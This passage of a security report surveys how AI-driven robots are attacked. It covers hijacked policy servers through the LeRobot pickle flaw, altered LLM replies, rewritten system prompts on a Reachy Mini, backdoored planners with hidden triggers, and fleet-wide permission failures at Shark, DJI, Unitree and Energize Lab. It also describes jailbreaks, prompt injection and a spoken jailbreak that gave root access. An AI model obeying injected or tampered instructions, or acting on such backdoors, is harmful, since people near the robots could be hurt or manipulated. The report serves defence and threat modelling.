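# Detecting hijacked cloud models and containing local permission attacks in robots

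## What does a cloud model do for a robot, and what can be attacked?

Cloud robotics means running part of a robot's software on remote computers. The robot sends camera images, sensor readings and a person's instructions over a network, and a server returns a description, a plan or a set of movements. In recent systems, the server often runs a cloud model, an AI model that interprets the robot's inputs and returns plans or motor commands. This lets a small robot use a very large computer. Anyone who controls the server or the network connection also gains some control over the robot, which may be heavy and close to a person.

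The two broad ways to attack the system are to take over the cloud side, so that the robot acts on the attacker's instructions, and to gain permissions on the robot's own computers. The difference is easiest to see by following one command through the system.

### One command, from microphone to motor

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a robot to fetch a cup. A microphone records the request and a camera records the room. Speech recognition turns the request into text, and vision software turns the image into a description of the scene. Much of this software runs on an onboard computer, usually under Linux. The robot's programs exchange messages there through ROS 2, widely used open-source software that lets one program publish data, such as camera images, and another receive it.

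The request may then go to an edge server, an on-site machine that is typically a single workstation in a factory, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The edge server combines the request with the scene description, a record of what the robot has done so far and the model's standing instructions, called the system prompt. It then sends all of this to the cloud model.

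*Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of such standing instructions, based on work with four commercial robots. The model must return a spoken reply and an action from a fixed table, such as walking a set distance or turning left. If the request is ambiguous, unsupported or unsafe, it must return no action. For the cup, the answer might be a short plan to go to the table, find the cup, grasp it and come back.

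The manufacturer's software matches each step of the plan to a skill the robot already has. Smaller models and control algorithms then work out a trajectory, and the motor controller drives the joints. The cameras record the changed scene, and the cycle starts again. Throughout, the robot streams telemetry (sensor readings and status reports), which the edge server uses for the next step and a human operator uses to monitor the robot.

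Some robots skip the planning step and use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model takes camera images and a text prompt and returns a "chunk" of 10 to 50 future actions, which the robot performs in order before requesting the next chunk. One well-known VLA, π0, runs about twice a second. A policy server is the computer that runs such a model and sends its actions over a network.

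Whether the model sends plans or chunks of actions affects how much an attacker can control. Altering a plan lets the attacker pick only from the skills that the manufacturer built in, while altering a chunk lets them pick the movement itself. The robot may carry out half a second of that movement before the next reply arrives.

### Why the model runs somewhere else

The main reason is model size. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compares OpenVLA, which has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), with an action predictor nearly a thousand times smaller, which has 7.4 million and can run onboard in real time. Stronger chips would let a robot run larger models onboard, but they add weight, heat and cost. Adamopoulos and colleagues measured delays up to three times longer on an embedded robot computer than on a high-end graphics processor reached over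 Wi-Fi. They also cite earlier work in which running the model onboard cut battery life by up to 45%.

Those figures come from servers inside the factory, so they are a good argument for moving the model off the robot but a weaker one for sending it to a distant data centre. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the data centre adds computing power that can grow with demand and one central place to manage models.

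Using a distant model adds delay, though. *Offload or Overload* (2026) splits the delay into computation, the wireless link and, for a cloud server, the wide-area network. A cloud round trip averages about 100 milliseconds, according to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, while a robot's fast control loop allows only tens of milliseconds. Large reasoning models take much longer. In *LocalNav* (2026), 475 navigation queries to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 10.86 seconds on average, including both the model's computation and the network. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the cloud's response describes the scene at the moment the camera captured it, so the cup may have moved by the time the response arrives.

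Many designers therefore split the work between the cloud and the robot. Slow decisions, like which cup to pick up or which route to take, go to the cloud, while quick reactions and joint control stay on the robot. Where to divide the work is still debated. Some systems fit the whole model onto the robot, and others send everything to the data centre. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ANNIE* that most VLA work already runs on cloud servers, but they gave no count.

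How much a hijacker can control also depends on how work is divided between the cloud and the robot. If the cloud sends only plans, the hijacker can send the robot to the wrong room or make it pick up the wrong object, but the robot's own controller still governs how its joints move. If the cloud directs every movement, the hijacker controls nearly everything the robot does.

### Two threats, and how they differ from tricking the model

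In cloud hijacking, an attacker gains control of what the robot receives from the cloud. There are four ways to do this: seizing the server, the connection, the model's standing instructions or the account that commands the robot. The attacker may not need to tamper with the model itself. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that a compromised cloud service can steer the model's decisions by changing the information that reaches it.

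An encrypted connection protects a robot against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone reads or alters messages between two parties who believe they are connected directly. It scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them or alter them unnoticed, and it lets the robot check a certificate that identifies the server. Encryption does little against a stolen account or rewritten instructions, or against a seized server, which can send bad plans over the same encrypted connection.

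In a local permission attack, someone on or near the robot gains rights on its computers that they were not given. The attacker usually wants root, the account with unrestricted rights on a Linux computer. Root can read any file and replace any program, which on many robots is enough to command the motors. Attackers usually start with a foothold, an initial and often limited form of access, gained for example through a flawed program that accepts radio messages from anyone.

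Jailbreaking means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection means planting instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a sign in front of the camera. Both trick the model while the server, the connection and the accounts keep working as their owners intended. A model that resists all such tricks therefore still can't protect a robot whose connection leads to the attacker's server.

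*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attacker on the network between a robot and its language model. The attacker intercepts the model's command before it reaches the motors and replaces it with an order to continue cleaning. The robot does the opposite of what the model commanded, and safety training for the model could not have prevented this.

The same survey describes an attacker who instead edits the robot's outgoing images and requests, and classes this as indirect prompt injection. That label seems unhelpful because it groups someone who had to break into the connection with people who hold up misleading signs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a better rule, which sorts attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system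 to a more trusted one. Under this rule, a spoken jailbreak, a planted sign and an edited network message belong to three different classes even if they cause the same crash, and the edited message counts as cloud hijacking.

Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected for their survey up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors and 29 involve the interface that turns decisions into actions, with some records counted under both. Networks, middleware such as ROS 2 and cloud services are among the areas with the fewest records. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers does not measure the danger, but there is less direct evidence about hijacked cloud services than about fooled cameras.

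A jailbreak can still lead to a local permission attack, mainly when the model holds permissions of its own. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, security researchers reported that they jailbroke the language-model agent on a Unitree humanoid robot with a single spoken or typed sentence, then ran their own code as root. The jailbreak would have been much less useful to them if the agent had no means of running code.

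A robot can also do the wrong thing without a break-in or a tricked model. Huang and colleagues describe a request to a Unitree G1 humanoid for a harmless piece of code that happened to contain the name of a punching move. The language model correctly treated this as a writing task, but the software downstream matched the name to a built-in skill, and the robot threw a punch. The cloud side is worth attacking in large part because a model's text can turn into motion with very little scrutiny.

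### A threat model for a robot with a cloud adviser

A threat model is a structured account of what attackers could do to a system and where. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents one for a single ground robot that works with an edge server and a cloud-hosted language model. It draws one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Everything else is outside both boundaries: the user, a separate camera that watches the workspace, services such as maps and weather, the physical surroundings, and the cloud model.

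Some defences treat the cloud model as an untrusted adviser, so no other part of the system may assume that its output is safe, correct or within the rules. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots, makes the harsher assumption that the attacker has full control of the planning model. This assumption is useful even for a commercial service that works well nearly all the time, because a mistaken model, a tricked model and a hijacked server can all send the edge server the same bad plan, and a check can catch that plan without identifying which of them produced it.

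Data crosses the two boundaries at six places:

1. Between the user and the edge server, with tasks going in and status reports coming out.
2. Between the edge server and the cloud model, with the prompt going out and the plan coming back.
3. From the separate camera to the edge server.
4. Between the system and outside services. The edge server may call these itself, or the cloud model may call them while it works on an answer.
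5. Between the edge server and the robot, with commands going out over a wireless link and telemetry coming back.
6. Between the robot and its surroundings, through its movements and its sensors.

At each crossing, the paper applies STRIDE, a standard software security checklist whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a false server answers in place of the cloud model. Tampering is altering data, such as a plan on its way back. Repudiation is denying having done something. No component in the modelled system keeps signed logs, so after an accident nobody could prove whether the operator, the model or an intruder caused it. Information disclosure is a leak, and the prompt is a valuable target because it combines the task, the scene and the session history. Denial of service includes flooding and jamming, which could leave a robot repeating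 its last action if it has no fail-safe. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights one should not have, as in local permission attacks. A running program can suffer all six threats, but a flow of data can suffer only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

Nagaraja and colleagues call the flow from the cloud model back to the edge server the most consequential in the design. An attacker who alters the model's reply can write the plan himself, and the edge server will turn it into commands. Reading the outgoing prompt reveals a lot about the building and the task, but an attacker who alters that prompt still depends on the model responding as he intends.

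In the modelled system, no component between the cloud and the robot checks whether a plan is safe. The program that talks to the cloud passes on whatever it receives, and the program that directs the robot dispatches any plan with the right format. An order to drive at full speed in a cramped room could therefore reach the robot. A badly written reply handler could also let a crafted reply run the attacker's code on the edge server.

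The paper also traces three complete attacks, which all pass through this point and become physically dangerous when the cloud model returns a plan. One starts with a malicious instruction from a user, another with text placed in view of the separate camera, and the third with a poisoned entry in an outside knowledge base, which the cloud model consults without leaving any record on the edge server.

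An attacker can reach a cloud server from anywhere, and the server may answer many robots, whereas tampering with the wireless link to a robot usually requires being near that robot. The link is still a serious target because it is closer to the motors, and a check on returned plans would miss a command that someone alters afterwards. According to the paper, any command on that link can have irreversible effects.

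The study does not cover poisoned training data or supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker plants something in the model before the robot's owner uses it. It also excludes groups of robots and attackers with the resources of a state. It assumes that attackers start without privileged access, though they may gain root along the way. Its model has not been tested on a physical robot, which the paper lists as a next step. The three attacks are credible because each rests on at least one published demonstration, but the study does not estimate how likely they are.

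The map also changes with the design. According to the paper, crossings 2 and 5 become a single boundary if the language model runs on the robot. This removes network attacks on the prompt, but it puts all the processing on one small computer, so root access to that computer is more valuable to an attacker.

### Where an attacker can start

An attacker's first options depend on his position, and a foothold in one position often leads to another. Even an attack that only works at short range can be serious. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained root on a Unitree G1 from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. The table lists the usual starting positions, and a serious flaw can remove the limits in its last column.

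| Attacker's position | What he can reach at first | What he usually still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the network between robot and cloud | The timing and volume of traffic. If encryption is missing or the robot does not check certificates, also images, requests and returned plans | The server, the accounts and the robot's own files |
| In a cloud account that commands the robot | Whatever the account's owner can do, such as sending tasks and reading status reports | Control of the model and root on the robot |
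| On the model server | The prompts and images that robots send to it, and the plans or actions it returns | Root on the robot, unless the software that handles replies has a flaw |
| Within Bluetooth range | The functions that the robot offers to nearby devices. On the G1 firmware that Modern Robotics & A.I. describes, this led to root | The cloud model and other robots |
| In a program on the robot | The files and devices open to that program, and often other programs' ROS 2 messages if the maker has not switched on ROS 2's security features | Root, and the motors if only a protected program can command them |

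## How can an attacker take over the model that a robot obeys?

An attacker can control what a robot receives from its cloud model in four main ways: breaking into the server, altering messages on the connection, rewriting the model's standing instructions, or getting the robot to use a different model. A stolen fleet account or device certificate can also let an attacker command robots without involving the model. The evidence for the four methods varies. Popular server software has a confirmed flaw, and researchers have attacked both the connection and the standing instructions on physical robots, but model substitution appears mostly in threat models.

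### Breaking into the server

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, lets a robot use a model that is too large for its own computer. Hugging Face's guide to this feature, *Asynchronous Inference*, describes two programs. The robot client runs on the computer connected to the motors and streams camera images and other observations to the policy server. The server works out the next chunk of actions while the robot performs the current one. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this arrangement for slow VLAs such as π0.

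In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a flaw in this feature as CVE-2026-25874. (CVE numbers are standard labels for publicly known software flaws.) According to the vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards institute, both programs loaded data in an unsafe format called pickle, received over a connection with no login or encryption. An attacker who could reach the programs over the network could run code on either computer.

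Pickle is a data storage format built into the Python programming language. Most data formats only describe values, such as a list of numbers. Pickle data can also contain instructions for rebuilding a program's objects, and those instructions can call functions. The receiving program follows the instructions as it loads the data, so a malicious sender can include a call that runs commands of their choice. Checking the data after loading is too late because the commands have already run.

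Hugging Face had already designed a safer format, Safetensors, for storing the numbers that make up a model. A Safetensors file contains a simple header and raw data, so loading it cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Valentin Lobstein, the VulnCheck researcher who found the flaw, pointed out this irony, The Hacker News (2026) reported. He also noted that LeRobot's programmers had added comments to silence a security tool's warnings about these lines.

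The robot client also loads pickle data when it collects its next actions, so a malicious server can take over the computer that drives the motors, just as a malicious client can take over the server. An attacker could combine the two attacks by breaking into the server and then waiting for robots to request actions.

A login and encryption would keep strangers away from the server, but they would not stop a seized server from attacking its robots. The robot also needs a data format that cannot run code. Without one, an attacker who hijacks the cloud server can use it to run code on the robot. That code would start with the robot client's permissions, and because the client must be able to command the motors, the attacker might not need root.

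The attacker needs a network path to the server, but no account and no help from a user. The server in Hugging Face's example accepts connections only from the same computer, and with that setting it can't be reached from the network. But the main reason to use a policy server is to run it on a separate, more powerful machine, and the owner must then open it to other computers.

After breaking in, the attacker can choose every action the server returns and read every image robots send. The Hacker News also lists theft of passwords and model files, and attacks on other machines in the network. The robot client would probably accept the malicious actions, since they would come from the usual address in the usual format. Actions arrive in chunks of 50 by default, which is about 1.7 seconds of movement at 30 actions a second. The client blends overlapping chunks to keep the movement smooth, which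 would make the change from genuine to malicious actions less abrupt.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, from the day after publication. CISA noted that a proof-of-concept attack existed, that attackers could automate it, and that a successful attack would give them total control of the vulnerable software. It did not mark the flaw as under active attack.

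Another researcher had reported the same problem in December 2025. The LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January and said this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so security in deployment had not been a strong focus. That fairly describes how the project began, but companies now recommend the feature to people who own real robot arms.

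OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an open vulnerability database entry, lists nine affected LeRobot releases, from 0.3.2 to 0.5.1. The LeRobot team planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on July 7, 2026, but it is unclear whether that version contains it. The release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions "hundreds of bug fixes" but not this flaw, and OSV still listed no fixed version on July 16. Hugging Face also tells anyone who needs an older NVIDIA model to stay on version 0.5.1, the newest release on OSV's list. Owners should keep both programs on a closed network until they have confirmed in the code that 0.6.0 fixes the flaw.

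LeRobot had a related problem before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers versions up to 0.3.3, in which the code for remotely operating a robot called LeKiwi did not check who was connecting. The attacker had to be on the local network, and the flaw is rated only medium severity.

### Altering messages on the connection

An attacker who can change messages between the robot and the server does not need to break into either. Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tried this on a vacuum robot that took its decisions from ChatGPT. They first used a command-line simulation, then a tabletop setup, and finally a commercial vacuum robot, to which they added object-detection software and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that exchanged messages with ChatGPT in JSON, a simple text format.

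The attacker in this study can read, insert and change those messages. Shaikh and colleagues call this a gray-box attacker, meaning one with partial knowledge of the system. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* defines a gray-box attacker as one who might know which model the robot uses and how programs communicate with it, but has no access to the motor controllers.

Shaikh and colleagues tested four attacks on ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the attacks used prompt injection to change what the model was asked, and the other two changed its answers. They found that a remote attacker could bypass safety rules, override motor commands and give the user false feedback. False feedback makes the other attacks harder to notice, since the user might hear that the robot has stopped while it is still moving.

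An attacker can give the model a false picture of the room by changing what the robot sends. For example, Gong and colleagues describe removing an obstacle from the message. The model may then make a plan that is sensible given the message but drives the robot into the obstacle. Better safety training would not help much because the model has no sign of the danger. Different models might make different plans from the same altered message, though.

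Altering the model's answer before it reaches the robot is more direct than manipulating the prompt, and it works with any model. The three models in the study are now several generations old. Newer ones might better resist a manipulated prompt, but that would not protect the robot from an altered answer.

An attacker who controls the model's replies can also do harm without ordering any dangerous movement. The threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues includes replies that make the robot's software plan the same task over and over, so the robot never does its work and the owner may run out of cloud credit.

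The vacuum study assumes an attacker who can already read and alter the messages, so it is good evidence of what follows from a broken connection but not of how often attackers can break one. The attack is most realistic where a developer has left out encryption or the certificate check. In the affected versions of LeRobot, for example, someone on the network path could change the robot's observations or actions without breaking any encryption. The altered messages would look ordinary to the robot.

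### Rewriting the standing instructions

Encryption doesn't help if an attacker can change the instructions before the robot's software sends them. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attack on the Reachy Mini Lite, a small consumer robot from Pollen Robotics with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a motorised head. The robot plugs into a PC, which runs its conversation software and connects it to a language model in the cloud.

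The software stores each of the robot's "personalities" as a profile, which consists mainly of a system prompt. Owners can edit profiles on a web management page. In version 0.8.0, which the researchers tested, enabling this page at startup let any device that could reach the PC over the network use the page without a password. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi could save a new profile and switch the robot to it. The software would then start a new session with the cloud model and send the stranger's text as the system prompt.

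The researchers first tried to manipulate the model through its conversation channel. They wrote eleven prompts by hand to extract the system prompt, use tools without permission and bypass safety rules, among other aims. They counted all eleven as failures, although in one case the model accepted a false claim that the user was an administrator and saved it to the robot's memory. The claim did not lead to any unauthorised behaviour in that session.

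They then changed the profile through the management page, once from the PC and once from another device on the same network. Both attempts worked, and each took less than two seconds. The robot replied in French after the first change and in Spanish after the second. A planted profile also remained after the software restarted, so an attacker would not have to stay on the network.

The eleven failures and two successes are not really comparable. Akingbola and colleagues acknowledge that a few handwritten prompts are a weak test of a model, and that an automated jailbreaking tool might have done better. The stronger finding is that the attacker did not have to persuade the model, because the robot's software delivered the new instructions as if the owner had written them.

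It is less clear how far the model would follow such instructions. Akingbola and colleagues argue that a model's resistance to malicious conversation doesn't matter once an attacker controls the system prompt. That resistance can't stop the attacker from changing the prompt, but the genuine model was still running with its safety training, and it had no reason to refuse a request to speak French. It might have resisted more if the system prompt had told it to hurt someone.

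The study also measured a change only in the robot's speech. The researchers list misuse of the camera, microphone and motors as possible next steps but did not test these on the robot, so the study is weak evidence about movement. The same access could be much more dangerous on a robot whose system prompt contains its table of allowed actions, since the attacker could change which action the model chooses for a request. With a small social robot, the more immediate worry is that people trust it. In a care home, for example, an attacker could use a familiar robot to persuade a resident to do something harmful.

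The attacker, who could be a house guest or a visitor to a care home, usually has to be on the same local network as the PC. Many office and guest networks stop wireless devices from contacting each other, which would block the attack. A malicious program on the PC could use the same management page. An attacker outside the network could use a malicious website. If someone on the local network opened it, the site could save a new profile but not activate it. The researchers rated both the main flaw and the website flaw 6.5, or medium severity.

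Akingbola and colleagues also looked for the same mistake in 59 public code repositories. Twelve were actual robot or embodied-agent applications, and the researchers could read the source code of 11. Ten of these let anyone who could reach them change something without logging in, and the other was open because of its framework's default settings. One of the applications accepted motor commands this way, so the mistake can expose movement as well as speech. But this was hobbyist and student code, and the survey gives no estimate for commercial robots.

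The researchers' main recommendations are simple. The management page should require a login, accept connections only from the same PC unless the owner decides otherwise, and alert the owner when a profile changes. Pollen Robotics' software already limited its separate hardware-control service to the local PC, so the open management page looks like an oversight. Without an alert, the owner would see little sign of an attack until the robot behaved oddly, because the robot would still be connected to its usual server and model.

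### Substituting a different model

An attacker can also replace the model itself with a different one, or with a copy of the genuine model that the attacker has retrained to misbehave.

Gong and colleagues describe supply-chain attacks in which a malicious file reaches robots through a trusted channel, such as a download site or an update service. The attacker needs access to the publisher's account or systems rather than to the robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups update services with the shared models that serve whole fleets. A single altered model could reach every robot in such a fleet.

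An attacker can also redirect the robot to another server, for example by changing the address in its settings. If the robot checks certificates properly, the attacker must also obtain a certificate that the robot accepts or change the list of certificates it trusts. The affected versions of LeRobot did not check certificates. A redirected client would have accepted actions from the attacker's model and could also have run the attacker's code.

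An intruder or a dishonest employee at the provider can also substitute the model. Providers regularly replace the model behind a product name with a newer version, so a robot that identifies the model only by that name has no simple way to tell an upgrade from an attack.

An attacker might also be able to make a LeRobot policy server load a different model. According to Hugging Face's guide, the server starts without a model and loads whichever one the client names when it first connects. The server requires no login, so it cannot distinguish the robot's owner from a stranger. The public records of the flaw describe code execution, not a model swap, so this attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

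Nagaraja and colleagues describe a related threat in which the attacker replaces a skill instead of the model. The cloud model returns a correct plan, but when the software looks up each skill by name, one name leads to a tampered program. A check of the model and its plan would find nothing wrong. This too comes from a threat model, not an experiment.

Researchers have demonstrated part of the substitution threat by showing that an altered model can hide its purpose. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* cites work in which researchers gave language-model planners extra training, called fine-tuning, so that a particular command or object in the surroundings triggered a harmful series of actions. The trigger can look harmless, and a robot using such a model could work normally for a long time before encountering it. Liu and colleagues count such hidden behaviour as a supply-chain attack, even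 if the trigger is an object in front of the camera, because the attacker first tampered with the model during training.

These experiments show what a malicious model could do once a robot is using it, but not that an attacker could get the model past a manufacturer's update system or into a provider's data centre. The evidence for that step comes mainly from threat models and from how widely robots share models and updates.

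### Which routes leave the genuine model running?

The table compares the routes, with the connection split according to which message the attacker changes.

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker controls | What reaches the robot | Is the genuine model still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A flaw or stolen login that gives control of the server | Every reply, and possibly code on the robot | Replies from the usual address | It can be, but the attacker can ignore or replace it |
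| Connection, outgoing messages | A position on the network and missing or broken encryption | What the model knows about the scene and the request | Genuine replies to false information | Yes |
| Connection, incoming messages | The same | The plan or actions | Altered replies in the right format | Yes, but its answers do not arrive intact |
| Standing instructions | Access to the settings that contain the system prompt | What the model treats as its owner's wishes | Genuine replies that follow the attacker's instructions, unless the model refuses | Yes |
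| Substitution | Control of an update, the server's address or the provider's systems | Which model answers | Replies from the wrong model, which may look normal | No |

A test of the model's identity could detect a substitute, but it would miss changes to the connection or the instructions if the genuine model still answered the test. Checking the server's certificate can expose a false server, but not a break-in at the real one or a provider's decision to start running an altered model. Both checks would have passed in the Reachy Mini Lite experiment, because the attacker had changed only a text file on the owner's PC.

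## How can a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud expose a whole fleet?

Many robots also take orders from a command service run by their manufacturer. When an owner taps "clean the kitchen" in a phone app, the app sends the request to the manufacturer's server, which passes it to the robot. An attacker who gains control of this service can give orders as if they were the owner. This form of cloud hijacking works through the account that commands the robot and doesn't require tampering with an AI model. Only one of the four cases below involved changing how a robot's own model behaved.

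### How the server decides who may command a robot

The server first has to recognise each robot, so the manufacturer gives every robot a device identity, usually a serial number, a digital certificate and a matching secret key. The robot uses the key to prove that the certificate is its own, so the key should never leave the robot.

Account binding then links the robot to a person. During setup, the owner logs in through the app, and the server records the robot's serial number under the owner's account. The app also receives a token, a temporary digital pass it attaches to later requests so the owner does not have to type a password each time.

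Message permissions determine what each certificate or token allows. Many connected devices exchange messages through MQTT, a system in which programs post messages to named channels, called topics, and other programs subscribe to them. A robot might have one topic for incoming commands and another for status reports. Its certificate should let it read from the command topic and post to the status topic, but give it no access to any other robot's topics.

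Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what they are allowed to do. A hotel key card that opens every room would pass authentication, because the hotel issued it, but the hotel has failed at authorisation by not limiting the card to the guest's own room.

### One secret, 10,000 robots

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 robots, each with its own certificate and key. Someone buys robot 42, opens it and copies its key to a laptop. The laptop can now log in to the company's server as robot 42. If the company set its permissions correctly, the buyer can read robot 42's commands and send false reports about it, but can't reach the other 9,999 robots.

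Now suppose the company gave every certificate permission to use every topic in the fleet, so that one extracted key gives access to 10,000 robots. The buyer logs in as robot 42 and posts a command to robot 7,311. The server confirms that the certificate is genuine and delivers the command. Robot 7,311 receives it from its usual server over its usual encrypted connection, so checking the server's identity would not help.

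Over-broad permissions become more dangerous as the fleet grows. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its key each year, a company with correct permissions would expect about ten exposed robots a year. With over-broad permissions, one lost key exposes the whole fleet, and the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. An attacker could also buy a robot and extract its key.

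### Shark vacuums: 1.5 million seen, one taken over

In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 published almost exactly this flaw in Shark's connected vacuums, which use Amazon's cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that tokay0 took one vacuum apart and extracted its certificate, which required physical access. The certificate's permissions covered the topics of any Shark device in the same Amazon region (a geographical group of data centres).

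The vacuums also accepted a cloud command that could run other commands on their onboard computers. Using the first vacuum's certificate, tokay0 sent such a command to a second vacuum he had bought, which was a different model. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, describes this as root access. According to CyberInsider, tokay0 could then control the second vacuum's movement. The tested devices also stored home maps and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords, and models with a camera gave access to live video. A stolen Wi-Fi password could give an attacker a way into the rest of the home network.

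According to news reports, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different serial numbers in one region over 24 hours. Of these devices, 673,816, or about 44%, sent replies suggesting that they supported the command feature. He took over only one vacuum, and both vacuums in the test were his own. The replies are good evidence that he could have reached very many devices, but they don't show that a command would have worked on each of them.

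The number of certificates with the fault is even less certain. An older firmware version on another Shark vacuum had stricter permissions, so the company may have introduced the mistake later. An attacker needs only one faulty certificate, however, so the total matters less.

SharkNinja, the manufacturer, acknowledged the report in March 2026 but did not fix the flaw until July 20, a week after tokay0 published on July 13. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the company made the fix in its cloud, so owners had nothing to install, and that there is no public evidence of criminal use. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

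### DJI's Romo and Energize Lab's companion robots

An attacker can sometimes reach a robot without opening it. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own app. According to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded to the app.

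The server recognised Azdoufal as a customer but failed to check which vacuums were his. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials gave him access to live cameras, microphones, maps and status data in 24 countries. He told The Verge that he could also control the vacuums remotely, and that he had tested this with a friend. TechSpot put the total at more than 10,000 DJI devices. There are no public reports of criminal use, and Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge instead of exploiting them.

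DJI blamed a "backend permission validation issue" and released two automatic patches, on February 8 and 10. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, a spokesperson initially said that DJI had fixed the flaw the week before, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed The Verge thousands of robots still reporting in, including the journalist's own review unit. He also said that other flaws remained, including a way to bypass the camera's PIN.

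DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection, but encryption didn't protect the data because Azdoufal had logged in and the server sent it to him. Storing data in a particular country doesn't solve this either. DJI says it uses servers in the United States, and Azdoufal reached them from Spain.

In October 2026 The Verge reported another discovery by Azdoufal, at Energize Lab, maker of the small companion robot Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. The service had also stored photographs of children and short audio recordings at public web addresses.

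To test the access, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then remotely changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat.

This is the only case here that affected a model's behaviour, and it goes further than the Reachy Mini experiment, in which the researchers only changed the robot's language. Some of the model's safety training seems to have held, since the robot still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. In a later test, though, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. It is unclear whether the model wrote these lines or the robot spoke text that Azdoufal had supplied, but a child would hear the same commands either way.

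Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every Energize Lab robot at once, but he demonstrated them only on the reporter's robot. The reports describe altered speech and exposed data but mention no control of movement or criminal use. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) also reports the exposed conversations and altered personality. The company would not answer questions, so it is unclear whether it has fixed the flaws.

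### A master key for Unitree's Go1

In March 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with a remote-access service that Unitree had not told customers about. The service, CloudSail, started when the robot did and opened a tunnel, a private connection through which someone elsewhere on the internet could reach the robot. Anyone with the right management key could use the tunnel to any connected Go1, because the service didn't tie each robot to its owner's account.

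Makris and Finisterre obtained a working key to the robots' cloud service. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active. Anyone with the key could open a robot's control page and live cameras without logging in. If the owner had never changed the factory password, an attacker could also take over the onboard computer and try to reach other machines on the same network. Some of the robots had connected from universities such as MIT and Princeton, according to CyberInsider.

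The two researchers confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. They called the service a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in, but could not say whether Unitree had intended it for surveillance. Makris told Axios, in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, that it might simply be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

Unitree called the Go1 flaw a security vulnerability. It said hackers had illegally obtained the management key of a third-party service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It added that such services are common in robots and that its newer models were unaffected. Unitree explained how outsiders got in, but not why customers had never heard of the service. It is unclear whether "hackers" meant Makris and Finisterre or someone else. OpenCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025) lists only a proof of concept, not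 confirmed criminal use.

According to AHA!'s public advisory, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), Unitree cancelled the key on March 23, two days after the researchers published. GMT8 Press reported that Unitree gives the date as March 24 and says it shut down the whole tunnel service on March 29. The researchers had first raised their suspicions with the company in December 2023. AHA! still advises owners to disable the tunnel program on the robot because a new key could reopen the tunnel.

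| Case | What gave access | What it exposed | Repair | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
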